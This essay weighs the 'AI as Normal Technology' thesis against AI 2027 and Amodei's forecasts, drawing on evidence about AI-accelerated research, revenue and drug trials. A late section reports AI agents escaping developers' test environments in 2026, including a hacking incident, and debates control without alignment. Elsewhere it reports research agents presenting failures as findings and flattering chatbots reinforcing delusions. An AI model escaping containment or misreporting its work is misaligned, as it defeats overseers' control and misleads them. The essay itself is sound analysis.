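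He also thinks they look at the wrong users. Hospitals and courts are cautious, but individual doctors and lawyers can use a chatbot without asking permission. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys usually lump together very different uses. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sides' figures for doctors differ so much that the surveys must have measured different things.

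The more important part of Alexander's argument concerns AI companies, governments and armed forces, which are the users who matter most in *AI 2027*. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use it in their own research. If self-improvement can begin inside a few companies, hospitals that are slow to adopt AI won't delay it, though they might still delay the benefits for patients.

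Alexander also questions whether learning from the real world has to be slow. A teenager can learn to drive passably in 10 or 20 hours, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may only show that current AI learns inefficiently. This is a strong objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor treat the need for so much experience as a fact about the world, when it could be a limitation of today's methods. It has less force for drug trials, where even a perfect learner would have to wait for patients to respond.

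The two sides disagree most concretely about forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, and that good human teams with simple tools are already close to that limit. Alexander sees no reason why the limit should be where humans are now. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and better ways of combining forecasts improved on their results.

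Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant that human forecasting has a fixed biological limit. They say better polls and training can improve forecasts, and AI may help humans improve too. They deny only that forecasting is like chess, where enormous computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. This clarification makes their prediction more reasonable but harder to test, because the humans being compared with AI can keep getting better tools.

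Alexander accepts that control is useful for safety while AI is roughly as capable as people. But he compares using it against anything much smarter to using basic computer security against the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Besides using passwords, intelligence agencies try to make sure their own staff aren't working for the enemy, which is closer to alignment.

He also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. He points out that in early March 2020, some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic because it depended on assumptions nobody had yet proved. He is right that uncertainty about whether a danger exists is no reason to act as if it doesn't. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject drastic measures partly because such measures could make more familiar dangers worse.

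Narayanan and Kapoor appreciated the effort but said the response "mostly talks past us", and they declined to answer it point by point. They said self-improvement was central to Alexander's view but not to theirs. That is true, but his objection is still relevant, because they are wrong about a great deal if he is right about self-improvement.

### The joint statement

In the same September 2025 guide, they announced they were working with the *AI 2027* authors on a list of points both groups agreed on. The list appeared that November as Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

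Its eleven points include a shared test of the thesis. The signatories define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that, in that case, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

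They all say that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and they support independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. The *AI 2027* team still thinks that other forms of control will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so alignment will be essential.

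The two groups' long-term forecasts still differ widely. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet all of them thought the world would probably look much the same in early 2029, so a few uneventful years would be little evidence of who is right.

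### Other readers and the word "normal"

The thesis supports some accelerationist positions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose strict nonproliferation, want governments to help AI spread through the economy, and consider extinction by misaligned AI speculative. But they also want rules on how companies use AI, and they worry about inequality and concentrated power. They call a "Manhattan Project for AGI" misguided and argue that being a few months ahead of China matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive, which weakens one of the main arguments for racing.

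Narayanan and Kapoor report that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries welcomed the essay because it matched what they were seeing at work. The New York Times ran three opinion pieces discussing it within about a month, one of them by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu. A 2026 post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a possible explanation that has no bearing on whether the thesis is correct.

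Even some sympathetic readers dislike the title. Zuckerman's review in Prospect, *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), raises the objection that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humanlike AI would force society to debate whether it was conscious and deserved rights, which no earlier technology has done. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is an exception to everything people know about technology.

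### Self-improvement becomes a condition

Narayanan and Kapoor devote only a few sentences of the April 2025 essay to recursive self-improvement. They allow that it might be possible but expect automation to increase gradually instead. They also say that whether it happens has little bearing on AI's effects, because benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not developing it. In a follow-up that spring they went further, writing that self-improvement might bring "some discontinuities in impact" and calling for early warning systems for it.

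By September, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained that they did not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. In the joint statement two months later, Kapoor and colleagues agreed that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic and that governments should watch for it.

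In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and he did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor had therefore admitted the possibility of a discontinuity almost from the start, but only as an aside, whereas by 2026 they had made the whole framework conditional on its not happening. This is a bigger concession than it sounds, because in April 2025 they had said their argument for slow effects would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". If self-improvement could invalidate the framework, the speed of AI research does matter to their thesis.

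## Where the two positions part, and what the evidence shows

Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat Amodei as a fellow moderate, and they are wary of compromise. In September 2025 they wrote that *AI 2027* and their own essay rest on very different accounts of how technology changes society, and that mixing the two risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They expect that if their view is wrong, it will be wrong as a whole. They suggested that readers looking for a middle ground might already have found it in "AI as Normal Technology". After all, they say their expectations about jobs are more aggressive than those of most economists who study the subject.

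Some mixtures are inconsistent. The joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, explains why strong AGI would break the usual pattern. When AI automates one task today, people move to another that it can't do, and that task limits how fast things change. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at the new task too. Someone who expects it in 2030 therefore can't also expect a shortage of human labour to keep slowing change, as it did with earlier machines.

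Other mixtures are consistent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their economics and reject their views on safety, as Thompson does. A reader can also expect AI to greatly speed up AI research while hospitals take decades to reorganise, since laboratories and hospitals face different obstacles.

### The four-quadrant chart

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL and used a chart to explain its outlook. The vertical axis measures how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis how seriously they take the bottlenecks. STABL takes both seriously, so it goes at the top right. People who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them go at the bottom right. Kapoor and colleagues give the example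 of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

The top left is "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will transform society by removing the bottlenecks. They say many AI chief executives hold this view, and link to Amodei's forecast of a compressed century as an example. They also put some of the industry's strongest critics there, because people who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe also assume that capability determines nearly everything.

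The label is unfair to much of *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and his list of limiting factors includes several that Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise, such as slow experiments, laws and habits. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of them over time, and says the key question is how fast and in what order this happens. The label better fits his remark that AI's development and many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. Kapoor and colleagues think the benefits depend on whether people reform their institutions, which is not guaranteed.

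Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how quickly AI can get around them and how much of that work people will have to do.

### Drug trials

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. Statistics supports his argument, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works half as well needs about four times as many patients. Regulators also approve very effective drugs more readily. Amodei points out that COVID vaccines were approved in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If each drug took about a year from start to finish, and researchers tested many at once and needed only a few tries, he thinks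 medicine could still change radically in five to ten years.

A treatment with a large effect can be tested on fewer patients, but the trial isn't always shorter. The COVID vaccine trials produced results quickly partly because the virus was so widespread that unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it. A trial of a drug against a slow disease has to last until untreated patients get noticeably worse. Amodei sees this problem with drugs against ageing, which happens over decades, and hopes that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, will reduce the need to learn from human trials.

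Kapoor and colleagues use the same example. In their account, determinists say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and their opponents reply only that trials are the bottleneck. STABL would mean starting from that bottleneck and looking for ways to make trials faster, for instance by finding out what stands in the way of testing drugs in computer simulations. But Amodei also wants to improve the trial system, and suggests new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. The two sides want similar reforms, but Amodei is more confident that clever AI will help bring them about. His confidence is doubtful, because a regulator or a legislature still has to agree to the reforms.

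Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with the help of AI to treat a lung-scarring disease, gives some idea of how fast drug development moves today. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received the drug in September 2026, and approval should take another three to four years if all goes well. At that speed, a decade allows two or three final trials in a row. If drugs took one year, as Amodei forecasts, it would allow ten rounds of learning. This example doesn't refute his forecast, because powerful AI in his sense did not design rentosertib and nobody expects the drug to work as dramatically as a good vaccine. It does show that finding a drug with AI leaves the last and slowest stage largely unchanged.

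### AI doing AI research

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

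METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3.

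METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

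Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic had also been more reassuring in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was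 low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The amount of code produced is weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption about AI-written code, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

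Agents look much less impressive when they have to do research by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and full web access. The human authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

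The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unused. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

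Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They had also already answered the question their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, have a theory to defend. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They also had a reason to avoid anonymous peer review, because when NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, about half of the accepted ones would have failed the second time. Older results are consistent with theirs. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once experts had carried the ideas out.

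These findings are compatible because METR studied a company in which people choose the questions and AI does a growing share of the work, while Kirgis and colleagues studied AI working without people. The joint statement predicted something similar, that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so", because something else would become the bottleneck. A doubling is arguably dramatic already, and it makes Narayanan and Kapoor's remark in September 2025 that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement look overconfident.

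Still, a constant doubling of the pace would fit ten years of progress into five, which is not an explosion. Self-improvement in the *AI 2027* sense requires the speed-up to keep growing, and one measurement isn't enough to tell whether it will. Repeating METR's assessment every few months would help a lot, particularly if Anthropic redacted less. So would repeating the research test with newer models, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to do on more papers. Epoch AI, a research group, has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. If the ratings for choosing questions and abandoning bad ideas rise as quickly as those for coding, Narayanan and Kapoor's position will be much harder to defend.

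### From theorems to the economy

In 2026 AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. If mathematics counts as science, this already contradicts the joint statement of November 2025, in which both groups wrote that even in early 2029 AI would be unable to "independently discover new science". But it is weak evidence about how fast AI will change the economy. A proof is finished once someone has checked it. Nobody has to retrain staff, rewrite a contract or persuade a regulator, so most of the causal chain that Narayanan and Kapoor describe doesn't apply. They and the *AI 2027* team also agreed that AI would probably soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks, so success on those doesn't favor one view over the other either.

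Revenue is a better test. In comments on an article in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman's blog about AI, two *AI 2027* authors argued that the revenue of the leading AI companies closely tracks how useful AI is, and that by spring 2026 it had overtaken their forecast. Newman put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Some of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's own rate had.

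Eli Lifland, one of those two authors, thought that stories of businesses struggling to put AI to work deserve little weight compared with the revenue trend. Newman replied that revenue was extremely high for such a young technology, but also extremely low for AI as capable as the benchmarks implied. That shortfall seemed to him consistent with the stories of struggling businesses. Both can be right, because revenue measures what customers pay for AI and is a poor guide to what they have changed to use it.

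The wider economy has moved much less. Thompson found growth and unemployment still unremarkable in May 2026. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a November talk to historians, described the way people were taking up AI as "totally normal, and boring even". Enthusiasts try a tool and show others what it can do, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. The talk offers no adoption figures, so this is an expert's impression, but the speaker, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, is convinced that the tools are useful for historical research.

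Narayanan and Kapoor explain why AI nonetheless seems to be arriving so fast. People came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections improved, and many had used it at work or at a friend's house before getting it at home. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once, so they have to keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this rapid release deployment and say it shouldn't be confused with diffusion. They have also found that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, and that weren't causing the delay. The real obstacles can last for decades. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although its drawbacks are well known.

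The economic evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor, but it would look much the same if Amodei were right. His forecast covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and in 2024 he thought 2026 was about the earliest it could arrive. That period has barely begun, if it has begun at all, so an ordinary economy in 2026 doesn't count against his forecast. A few years of rapid growth in output per worker across many industries would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. If that growth hasn't appeared by the mid-2030s, despite AI that plainly meets Amodei's definition, he will have been wrong.

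### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents escaped developers' test environments. METR investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in one such case, a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper has concluded that the normal technology thesis has failed.

These incidents weaken the thesis in two ways. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But developers who know more about AI than nearly any of their customers failed to confine a program to a test environment, which is about as ordinary as control gets. More fundamentally, Narayanan and Kapoor thought society would have many chances to intervene because, as they said when restating their thesis, risks arise when people deploy AI, "not when it is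 developed". An agent that breaks out during testing can do harm before anyone has deployed it.

Casper's conclusion still goes too far. Computer security has always involved break-ins followed by repairs, and Narayanan and Kapoor never promised that control would work every time. Resilience is supposed to limit the damage when it doesn't. In the joint statement, they also called for not giving AI systems the power to cause a catastrophe. Their view allows for escapes that cause limited damage and lead to better defences, but it becomes much harder to defend if escapes continue after developers have taken the obvious precautions.

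Narayanan still defended the position in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Klein framed the issue as whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or resembles earlier revolutionary technologies enough that people already have a road map for dealing with it. The episode's title repeats the essay's distinction between being clever and being able to change the world. The distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring once an agent has an internet connection and can find weaknesses in other people's computers, because the agent can then use its intelligence to gain power that nobody chose to give it.

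To judge between Casper and Narayanan, we would need to know which defences were in place in each incident. If an agent exploited a weakness that a competent security team would have fixed, ordinary methods may be adequate and developers need to use them. If it defeated a well-protected system, control without alignment is in serious difficulty, which will grow as models improve.

### Forecasting and persuasion

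Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion should be easier to test. A fair forecasting contest would give an AI and a team of experienced forecasters the same questions on the same day and compare their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 on that question if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

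The organisers would have to decide in advance which tools the human team could use, because a team that could consult the model it was competing against should rarely lose by much. Limiting the team to polls, spreadsheets and discussion among themselves would be a much better test of whether forecasting resembles chess.

The most feared effects of AI persuasion have been slow to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people had predicted. Kokotajlo forecast powerful AI propaganda in a 2021 scenario and has acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared. But he points out that *AI 2027* did not predict much of it by mid-2026.

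But propaganda is a poor measure of what a chatbot can do in a long private conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention "AI psychosis", in which chatbots that flatter their users seem to have reinforced delusions, and say it surprised most observers. Those users were acting against their own interests, though nobody had set out to persuade them. These cases don't refute the prediction, because they don't show that AI is better than a skilled human manipulator at getting people to act this way. But a chatbot can talk to millions of people at a time, while a manipulator can work on only a few, so AI could do more harm than any human persuader without being more persuasive.
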